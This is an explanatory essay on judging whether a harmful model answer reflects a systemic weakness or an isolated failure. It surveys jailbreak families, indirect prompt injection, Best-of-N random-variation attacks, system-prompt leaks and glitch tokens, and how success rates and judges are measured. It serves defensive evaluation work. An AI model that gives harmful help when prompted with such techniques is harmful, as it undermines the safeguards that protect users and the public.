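# Telling systemic model weaknesses apart from isolated prompt failures

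## Language models, their safeguards and the ways they fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces likely continuations of text. With the right training, it continues a question with a useful answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. The developers try to stop their models from giving certain kinds of help, such as with weapons or breaking into computers, but the models sometimes give it anyway. Someone then has to decide how much they can infer about the model as a whole from one bad answer.

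Suppose a developer receives two reports, each containing one prompt and one harmful answer. In the first, a user who claimed to be writing a stage play got the model to explain how to forge a prescription. In the second, a user who claimed to be writing a novel got it to explain how to disable a shop's alarm. The reports look alike until the developer's staff vary the prompts. When they change "play" to "musical", the model refuses to help with the prescription, and it refuses every other rewording they try. But it still answers the alarm request when they change the novel to a film, write in Portuguese, or ask about a safe or a car instead, and it keeps answering across a hundred such variations.

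The prescription answer was specific to one prompt. The alarm answer points to a weakness, which is a lasting tendency to fail across a describable range of inputs. Blocking only the reported prompt would leave nearly all of those inputs unblocked. The reports alone didn't show this difference. Knowing how a model produces text, and what else stands between the model and its user, helps a developer tell which kind of failure it has and decide how to respond.

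### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. As *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, the model's real output is therefore a long list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next. The scores become probabilities through a formula called the softmax:

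$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model can set. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds the token to the text and starts again.

As a simplified example, suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with only two tokens: one that starts a refusal, with a score of 4, and one that starts a helpful answer, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses about 98% of the time and helps about 2%. At a temperature of 2, the same model helps with the same prompt about 12% of the time. Someone who tries the prompt once at the lower temperature will very probably see a refusal, while someone who tries it 200 times will probably see three or four harmful answers and may report one of them.

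The same prompt often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the program always takes the highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a test that sent each prompt ten times, at temperature zero, to two of Anthropic's models. The rate of exact matches between answers was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes such variation mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round the results of their additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend a little on how many other people are using the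 service, and a tiny change can swap two tokens that were nearly tied. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that successive requests may also go to different hardware.

A prompt has some probability of making a model fail, so it's a simplification to say that the prompt "works" or "doesn't work" on that model. One harmful answer shows only that the probability is above zero.

A language model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving the prompt and scoring the next token. Researchers can inspect activations while the model runs and use some patterns in them to predict a harmful answer before the user sees any of it.

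### What stands between the model and its user

After a model has learned to produce text, developers teach it to refuse by training it further on examples of requests it should turn down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, describes examples taken partly from real use and partly written around threat scenarios. The training also included attacks on the model, so that it would learn to withstand them. Refusal training can change behaviour substantially. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, training only makes the model likely to produce a refusal, and no separate rule inside the model forbids the other answer.

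For that reason developers put classifiers around the model. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic gave the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so they deliberately block some harmless cybersecurity requests to let fewer dangerous ones through. Classifiers also use computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that one earlier system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, and it cites these figures as a limit on that system's practical use.

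A product like ChatGPT combines several of these safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to detect discussion of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and passes anything it flags to a slower model that decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's activations. If it detects a bad pattern, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen while a further check decides whether to let it continue. Staff can also find misuse afterwards and ban the account. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts such defences by where they act: on the prompt before it reaches the model, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation), in training, while the answer is being written, or on the finished answer.

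The meaning of a failure depends on how many layers it got past. A harmful answer that reached a user of the product got past every layer that was supposed to stop it, while one from the bare model in a laboratory test got past only one. OpenAI notes that its jailbreak tests on Astra cover the main model without the production classifiers. If the staff in the alarm story had tested the bare model, they would have found a weakness in the model, but they would not have known whether the product had it too. The layers can also share a blind spot, and for biology OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make that less likely.

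### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the attacker takes a harmful request $P$ that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt $P' = \mathcal{T}(P)$. The attack succeeds if the model's answer to $P'$ fulfils the purpose of $P$. The answer has to be judged against the original request because the transformed prompt may look nothing like it. In the alarm story, disabling the alarm is the request and the novel is the transformation. Separating the two lets a tester keep the transformation and change the request, or the other way round.

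In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's software that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the model follows it. This is called indirect prompt injection. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. OpenAI also counts a direct kind, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

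In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C identifies a systemic weakness from how models work, without needing to count failures. When a recruiter uses a model to assess a candidate's CV, the recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between instructions and the material they apply to. If that is right, any successful injection is evidence of a general weakness, and filtering out known phrases won't fix it because an attacker can always find another phrasing. David C thinks the problem may never have a complete fix. Training has still made successful injections much rarer. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra.

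Researchers have published dozens of jailbreak methods. Most belong to a handful of families, each built on one basic trick:

- Role-play asks the model to speak as a character without scruples, or sets the request inside a story.
- Encoding disguises the request, for instance in a cipher, in computer code or in a language that the safety training covered thinly.
- Many-turn persuasion starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the request step by step, often building on the model's own replies.
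- Rewording means rephrasing the request until some version gets through, a job that attackers now often give to another language model.
- Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search program finds and adds to the end of a request.

These families are still standard test material. *TERM* (2026) tests a new defence against personas, optimised suffixes, encoded requests and attacks in several languages, and *JailMeter* (2026) includes attacks that split a request into harmless-looking fragments over several turns. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of taste. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) and Xu and colleagues each list seven families, but the lists differ. For example, *Guarding the Guardrails* treats impersonation and persuasion as separate families, while Xu and colleagues put both under strategies of human design. A finding that a model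 fails against "three families of attack" therefore depends on which list was used.

### Attack success rates and the judges behind them

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines as the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total number of conversations. The rate depends on what evaluators count as jailbroken and what they count as an attempt.

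A judge first decides whether an answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another AI model (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). The test in *Breaking the Assumptions* used a classifier, and three people checked a subset of its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Judges differ on whether to count an answer that is willing but useless, or confident but wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges with different definitions of success. A judge can also make mistakes, and may make them more often on one model's answers than on another's.

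Even a perfect judge can't make a test valid if the requests are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from an earlier study. Answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety.

The number of tries matters at least as much. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues take apart, a new method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31 on the same model. The new method had 392 tries at each request and put forward the best result. The established one had a single try. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability

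$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

and with $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ that already comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, to the older model Llama 2 7B Chat. With fifty tries per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for one try each. The two studies used different judges, but that could hardly explain the whole gap.

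This is why the same model can look nearly safe in one table and vulnerable in another. The 99.79% for Astra above is an average over single queries. On an outside benchmark of 1,810 curated injection attacks, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in fifteen attempts at a scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures can't be converted into each other because the attacks differ, but the second is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

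An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across requests. A rate of 20% could mean that every request succeeds one time in five, or that a fifth of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings on Llama 2 models, the average for a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had practically never succeeded gained a small chance. For the developer with two reports, that spread is more informative than the average.

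### Ordinary errors

These failures don't require an attacker. A model may solve a sum in one wording and miss it in another, which again raises the question of whether it slipped or can't really do that kind of sum. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research competition, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, decides. The organisers take a problem that a model solves every time and rewrite it in several ways, for example by rephrasing it, renaming things or adding a distraction. They call the answer robust if no kind of rewrite lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if any kind lowers it by 25 points or more.

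The strongest models now handle surface changes well. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 lost about 3% of its performance on average when mathematics problems were altered, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 8%, while some models with downloadable weights dropped to zero on certain alterations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expands 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 tests and likewise finds that the stronger of its four models handle changes that preserve the meaning.

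Models seem to fail on the competition's harder problems for a different reason. Ishraq and colleagues found that the rewrite that most often decided the label on these problems added a premise contradicting the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say that no solution exists. It was decisive in 43% of cases, against 10% or less for surface changes, though the estimate rests on only seven problems. In a separate test with contradictory problems, one small model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 samples. In 44% of them, it gave the answer to the original problem. Anyone who saw only one of those answers would probably have thought the model had made a mathematical mistake.

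## What makes a failure a property of the model

A failure is a single event, whereas a weakness is a disposition, meaning a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, but one broken glass doesn't prove that the rest of the box is fragile, since someone may have hit that one with a hammer. The developer with the alarm report has seen a failure and wants to know whether the model has a weakness. Engineers had to distinguish the two long before language models existed, and their vocabulary is a good place to start, though it fits a trained model imperfectly.

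### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the code that calculates refunds. The wrong sign is the fault, the wrong total in the computer's memory is the error, and the failure happens when a customer receives too much money. The fault is dormant until someone asks for a refund. Many errors never cause a failure, for example because the program overwrites the wrong number before using it.

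The fault is the part that lasts, so it looks like the natural counterpart of a weakness. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish solid faults, which engineers can trigger reliably, from elusive ones, which they can't. Most faults left in large, complex software are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A harmful answer that a model gives once in two hundred tries is similarly hard to reproduce.

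A programmer can point to the wrong sign in a program and correct it, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, its weights, and usually no particular weight is a mistake that someone made. The same weights that contribute to a harmful answer also contribute to good ones. The word "hypothesized" allows for a looser kind of cause, such as a gap in the training examples, which is often the best explanation anyone can offer for a trained model's failure.

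The analogy is also strained because the shop knows what a refund should be, while nobody has written a complete specification of what a chatbot should answer. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the model failed on the same answer.

### Vulnerabilities, kinds of weakness and flaws

Computer security has separate catalogues for single cases and for the conditions behind them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives a number to each exploitable hole in a specific product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the underlying conditions that can lead to such holes, such as path traversal, in which a program lets a user's file name lead outside the folder it should stay in. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records. The current version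 of the CWE, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

The tendency behind the alarm answers doesn't quite fit either list. It covers far more than one hole, but it belongs to one model, whereas a CWE entry is a type of weakness that many products can share. The CWE also has few entries on AI so far. In the April 2026 version, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contained 17 entries, only four of them specific to AI. MITRE acknowledges in a note in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath them. For instance, "role-play" is the name of an attack, but there is no agreed name for the weakness that makes a model vulnerable to it.

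NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models should rarely get CVE numbers. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because memorised data and susceptibility to adversarial prompts are "statistical behaviors" that all such models share. Its one likely exception is a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged through its training data.

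A number that meant only "attackers can jailbreak this model" would be useless. But NVIDIA's second question sometimes has a different answer. OpenAI's test results for Astra and its predecessor showed that an attack can work much more easily on one model than on another, and a customer could act on that information.

Many companies keep jailbreaks out of their vulnerability systems. OpenAI's (2025) policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and directs people who find them to other channels. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that such exclusions were common. Only 18% of the companies explicitly mentioned AI-related risks, and 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability.

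Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a "flaw" as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, whether or not an attacker can exploit it, so the term also covers bias. To avoid counting every odd answer as a flaw, they separate one-off errors, which fall within a model's expected error rate, from systematic ones. In their example, a spam filter is expected to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of such reports may change nothing. But a report that describes an easy way around the filter is valuable.

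A more recent definition, in *FLARE-AI* (2026), is less about the event and more about the disposition. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that *allow* a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a flaw, like a fault, can exist before anyone has run into it. The definition does not explain how a developer would know that a flaw is there.

### A definition

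Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$, with the model, its settings and the safeguards around it held fixed. For a set $S$ of related prompts, the average failure rate is

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} p(x)$$

A model has a weakness on $S$ when four things are true:

1. Someone can describe $S$ without listing its members, well enough to tell whether a new prompt belongs to it.
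2. $F(S)$ is well above the background rate, which is the average failure rate on a suitable set of comparison prompts.
3. The rate stays high on members of $S$ that played no part in finding the description.
4. Some change to the model or its training would remove these failures together and leave most other behaviour as it was.

For the alarm story, $S$ might be "requests for help with burglary, set inside a work of fiction". The natural comparison is the same requests without the fiction. If the model answers those just as often, the fiction has no effect, and the weakness is in how the model handles requests for help with burglary.

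Condition 3 is needed because one bad prompt can distort an average. Suppose a prompt makes the model fail 90% of the time, while 99 rewordings of it each fail at the background rate of 0.1%. The average over all hundred is about 1%, ten times the background rate, but the failure is isolated to one prompt. A fresh batch of rewordings would fail at the background rate. If each of the hundred prompts instead failed 5% of the time, the model would have a systemic weakness, even though no single prompt would look alarming and a tester who tried each one once would probably see about five harmful answers.

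How far above the background counts as "well above" depends on how bad the failure is and how often people send such prompts. CWE-1434, one of MITRE's four AI entries, covers models whose settings produce an "unacceptably high rate" of wrong or unexpected outputs, but MITRE leaves readers to decide what is acceptable. Avižienis and colleagues likewise call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". A developer can at least set the threshold before looking at the results.

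The average also depends on how testers choose the members of $S$. If ninety of their hundred variations are about shops and ten are about houses, the average will mostly reflect the results on shops.

Condition 4 is the hardest to check. Without its last clause, any group of failures would meet it, because a developer can remove them all by training the model to refuse everything. A long list of exceptions, one for each known failure, shouldn't count as a single change either, because it would remove any set of failures, related or not. The condition serves the same purpose as the fault in ordinary engineering, but doesn't require anyone to find a particular place in the weights.

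### Four ways a failure can be general

A tester who wants to know how far a failure extends can change the prompt or the model in four ways:

- Rewordings: keep the request and the trick, and change the words.
- Requests: keep the trick, and ask for something else that the model should refuse.
- Models: send the same prompt to another model.
- Attack families: keep the request, and try a different kind of trick.

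A failure can be general in one of these respects and narrow in another. A gibberish suffix might work on hundreds of requests but stop working when someone deletes one character, which makes it general across requests and narrow across rewordings. Suppose instead that a developer's refusal training left out one dangerous chemical. Role-play, a cipher and a plain question might all get an answer about that chemical, but none of them would get an answer about any other. That failure is general across attack families and narrow across requests. Saying only that either failure generalises would tell the developer very little.

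Testing other models can't enlarge $S$ for the model where the failure first appeared, but it can help identify the cause. If several models fail in the same way, they may share training data or a training method. Models built on the same base can still have different weaknesses. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies often tailor a system to each user, so a vulnerability may exist in one user's version and not in others.

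None of the four indicates how severe a failure is. A model that miscounts the letters in thousands of words has a very general weakness, but it does little harm. A failure can also be isolated to a single prompt and still be an emergency, for example if the model gives working instructions for a biological weapon. Cattell and colleagues allow for this by counting a single incident as an issue if it is unacceptable enough to the developer.

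### Glitch tokens

The definition's first hard case is the glitch token, which can cause failures that look isolated but aren't. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary from a smaller body of text than the one used to train the model. It starts with very short pieces and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones that often occur together, so a username that appears often enough in that smaller text can become a single token. If the username then hardly ever appears in the model's training text, the model never learns what to do with this glitch token, and prompts containing it can produce garbled or irrelevant answers.

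*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". Asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When a space was added to make "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. The failure disappeared because the space changed the tokens. Other prompts containing "fortawesome" are still at risk, and so are prompts containing any other token that the model handles badly. A tester who reworded the prompt and saw the failure disappear might well dismiss it as an accident and miss these risks. A failure that disappears after a small change is isolated only if it also doesn't predict other failures. To check that here, the tester has to keep "fortawesome" while changing the rest of the prompt, and also test other tokens.

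A model's weights can show which tokens it is likely to fail on. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, and if a token never appears in the training text, those numbers stay small or shrink towards zero. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used signs like this to rank the tokens of an open model, OLMo v1.7, from most to least suspicious. They then prompted the model to repeat each of its 49,575 tokens. A token failed if the model gave it a probability below 1% where an ordinary token would get a high one. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens, 175 (17.6%) failed, compared with only 16 (0.03%) of the other 48,582. This meets the first three conditions about as well as one could hope. They defined the suspicious set from the weights rather than from known failures, so every token in it was a new member.

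There is also decent evidence for a common cause. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo use the same tokeniser, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text as the tokeniser. In GPT-NeoX, 10 of the 993 most suspicious tokens failed the test, compared with more than 170 in OLMo. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different text, and it had 200 confirmed glitch tokens, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. These models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the results are what one would expect if the mismatch between the two bodies of text causes the failures. They also suggest that building the tokeniser from the model's own training text would remove many of these failures together.

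Glitch tokens are a general weakness across models, though individual tokens often don't carry over from one model to another. Land and Bartolo confirmed at least a few in every model they list, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. But *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about a third.

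A looser description produces a much larger set. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues, testing its close relative Llama 3.1 8B, counted 22,026, about 17% of the vocabulary. They included every token that the model could not repeat, could not spell or could not count the letters of. Their set probably mixes tokens that barely appeared in training with tokens the model uses well but can't spell, and there is no reason to expect one change to fix both.

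Their attempts at repair fit this suspicion. When they stopped the tokeniser from forming any of the known glitch tokens, 37% of the failures disappeared, but some normal tokens broke and the total number of glitch tokens went up. In another model, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token and also a step in building "Infrastructure", so blocking it broke a word that had worked. Tang and colleagues' own method, GlitchPatch, searches for the best substitute for each glitch token separately. Across ten models it fixed 85% of them on average and broke none of the normal tokens. This is an impressive repair but little evidence of a single weakness, because a table with thousands of separate substitutions is the kind of list that condition 4 rules out.

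### Memorised text, missed prompts and system prompts

A model sometimes reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. A prompt that brings out one newspaper article may reveal little about how the model handles other requests, and the failure is narrow in that respect. Yet Cattell and colleagues list the "divergence attack", with which researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT, among systematic errors. Both judgements can be right, because they concern different sets of prompts. The developer could stop prompts from bringing out this one article by deleting it and retraining. Stopping them from bringing out any training text takes a change that affects every document, such as differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can learn from any single example. A developer who has found one leaked article still has to find out whether the model leaks other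 training text.

Suppose a classifier lets a harmful prompt through and the model refuses it anyway. The product has not failed, because no harmful answer has come out. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, a component has failed but the error has stayed inside the system. The classifier may still have a weakness, and the developer may not notice it until the model is replaced by one that is less likely to refuse such prompts.

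How often the product fails depends on whether the two layers miss the same prompts. If the classifier's misses and the model's answers are independent for any given prompt, then

$$p_{\text{product}}(x) = p_{\text{classifier}}(x)\times p_{\text{model}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{classifier}}(x)$ is the chance that the classifier misses the prompt and $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ the chance that the bare model answers it. It's tempting to multiply the two averages over a whole set in the same way, but that can go badly wrong. Say the classifier always misses half of the prompts in $S$, and the model always answers half. Multiplying gives 25%. If the two halves are the same prompts, the true rate is 50%, and if they are opposite halves, it is zero. A weakness of the product is thus something a developer has to measure on the product, even with good figures for each part.

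Some failures, by contrast, exist only because of how one company set up its product. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry on prompt injection, gives the invented example of a joke-telling chatbot with a secret code in its system prompt. When a user asks about the secret, the chatbot tells a joke and reveals the code. MITRE's first remedy is to add an instruction never to reveal it. The better remedy is to remove the code from the system prompt, so that the chatbot has no secret to reveal.

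These failures can be removed without changing the model, so the weakness belongs to the product. MITRE accordingly attributes the weakness to how the product builds its prompts. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE list, the board's AI working group similarly believes that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

If the same model gives away secrets in hundreds of different products, the individual system prompts can't be the whole explanation. Each company could fix its own system prompt, but a change to the model would fix every product. To find out whether the weakness is in the model or the system prompt, a developer can vary the system prompt while keeping the model fixed, then vary the model while keeping the system prompt fixed. Sometimes either change removes the failures, and then there is no single right answer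 about where the weakness is. For example, David C and MITRE agree on what happens in a prompt injection, but David C attributes it to the model's design and MITRE to the application's, so they disagree about who should change something.

### Two objections

Every failure is in one sense a property of the model, because if the model helped to forge a prescription even once, its weights must have given that answer some probability. But the same is true of every good answer. A teacher wants to know whether a pupil misread one question or can't do fractions, because only the second predicts how the pupil will do on the next test. Similarly, the prescription answer and the alarm answer both reveal something about the weights, but the first helps predict the model's response to one prompt and the second helps predict its responses to thousands. Failures fall on a continuum between these two, and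 the definition draws a line across it for practical reasons, without claiming that isolated failures have no cause.

The opposite objection is more troublesome. Given any pile of failures, a determined person can find something they have in common. Suppose a tester has ten failed prompts and checks them for 1,000 features, such as whether a prompt mentions a month or contains a question mark. Suppose also that each feature appears in half of all prompts, independently of the others, and has nothing to do with failing. The chance that a given feature appears in all ten is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 features does is

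$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{10}}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

So the tester will probably find a pattern that fits perfectly by coincidence. A language model can easily suggest more than 1,000 patterns.

A tester can check whether a description fits the failures only by coincidence by writing it down and then trying new prompts that match it. If mentioning a month has nothing to do with failing, new prompts that mention a month will fail at the background rate. A description that just lists the ten prompts cannot meet condition 1, because no new prompts match it.

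An artificial description that combines two separate weaknesses, such as "burglary requests set in fiction, or prompts containing a glitch token", still passes this test. Anyone can tell whether a new prompt fits it, and the model will keep failing on new prompts of both kinds, so the first three conditions hold. Collecting more examples of the same kind won't show that the weaknesses are separate, but changing the model might. If a developer retrains it to refuse burglary requests in fiction and the glitch tokens cause as much trouble as before, the two groups of failures had different causes.

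## Repeating and rewording a prompt that failed

The easiest way to check a reported failure is to send the same prompt again. If the developer with the two reports sends the prescription prompt 300 more times and the model refuses every time, the harmful answer was rare. If half of the new answers are harmful, the prompt is a dependable jailbreak. Repetition measures only $p(x)$, the failure rate of that one prompt, and even that takes more tries than most people expect. To find out whether similar prompts also fail, the developer has to reword it.

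### What a few tries can show

A report with one prompt and one harmful answer records one failure in one try. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true failure rates that fit the result by the usual statistical standard, is then 2.5% to 100%. The prompt may fail every time, or it may fail one time in forty and the user happened to get a failure. Even the lower limit assumes that the user tried only once. If the user sent the prompt 200 times and reported only the one harmful answer, the evidence is much weaker, and the report may not mention the other 199 tries.

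Clean runs are also weaker evidence than they look. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 tries is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so a rate of about 1% is still just possible after 300 refusals in a row. As a rule of thumb, rates up to roughly $3/n$ remain plausible after $n$ tries without a failure, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tries. A rate of 0.1% matters when someone can keep trying, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries.

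These calculations assume that the tries are independent. At a temperature of zero they mostly aren't, because the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Three hundred near-copies of one refusal provide little more evidence than one refusal, so the developer should repeat the prompt at the settings that customers use.

### Why failures look weaker the second time

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 different prompts once each. Unknown to the tester, 990 of them fail by drawing a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the other ten fail 50% of the time. The tester can expect about 15 harmful answers, ten from the first group and five from the second. Each of those 15 prompts has a 100% failure rate so far, but when the tester runs them again, they fail only about 17% of the time on average, even though the model hasn't changed. The rate drops because the tester reran only prompts that had failed,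 and most of them had failed partly by chance. The tester can avoid this bias by estimating the failure rate from the reruns alone.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) observed this on a large scale in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack sends random variations of a request until one works, so every prompt it finds has been selected this way. When they sent the successful prompts another 100 times each at a temperature of 1, the models gave harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate was highest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46%) and lowest on Gemini 1.5 Pro (15%). At a temperature of 0, the same prompts tended either to work nearly every time or to fail nearly every time.

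A measured failure rate can also fall on re-running because the judge's verdicts vary. *The Great Pretender* compared counting an attack as successful after one harmful verdict from an AI judge with requiring ten out of ten. The stricter count lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature set to zero, the difference vanished, so it came entirely from inconsistent verdicts. The test sets were small, and in a set of ten prompts one changed verdict moves the result by ten points. A developer who sees a failure seem to disappear should check whether the model's answers changed or only the verdicts did.

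### How a judge's mistakes bury rare failures

A judge that is wrong 2% of the time can greatly overstate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers from a model that fails 0.1% of the time, so ten of them are harmful. The judge will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The developer sees a failure rate of 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate, and fewer than 5% of the flagged answers are real failures.

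It gets worse when testers count a prompt as successful if any one of many tries succeeds. With 300 tries at a prompt that never fails, the chance that this judge flags at least one answer is

$$1 - 0.98^{300} \approx 0.998$$

For this reason, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports each judge's false alarm rate separately from its accuracy. Hughes and colleagues, whose attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, read every flagged answer themselves. This is usually practical, because in the example above a person would have to read 210 answers and could ignore the other 9,790.

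Real judges can have error rates much higher than 2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several AI judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This is partly because people labelled only answers that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But flagged answers are the ones a developer has to sort through. Much of the apparent success of Best-of-N attacks also came from false alarms, because these attacks give the judge so many chances to make one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before believing any of them. This helps if the judge's mistakes are scattered, but it won't help much if something about the request misleads the judge every time.

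The measured success rate of repeating a request unchanged can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a success rate for repeated plain requests of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% when people read them informally. Repetition alone therefore probably drew harmful answers to a good share of the requests, but part of the effect may come from incoherent answers that contain neither a refusal nor anything useful.

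### Success grows predictably with the number of tries

Best-of-N jailbreaking is a very simple attack. A program randomly changes a harmful request, for example by scrambling some letters and switching capitals, and sends it to a model. If the model refuses, the program sends a new random variation of the original request, without using earlier results to choose the changes. Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack eventually worked on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending each unaltered request once had worked on 0.6% of them.

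The success rate rose smoothly with the number of tries $N$, approximately as

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. If $b$ is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many tries halve the left-hand side, so a success rate of 50% becomes 71%, and another factor of ten makes it 84%. From the first 1,000 text variations, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For the most vulnerable models their predictions were consistently too low.

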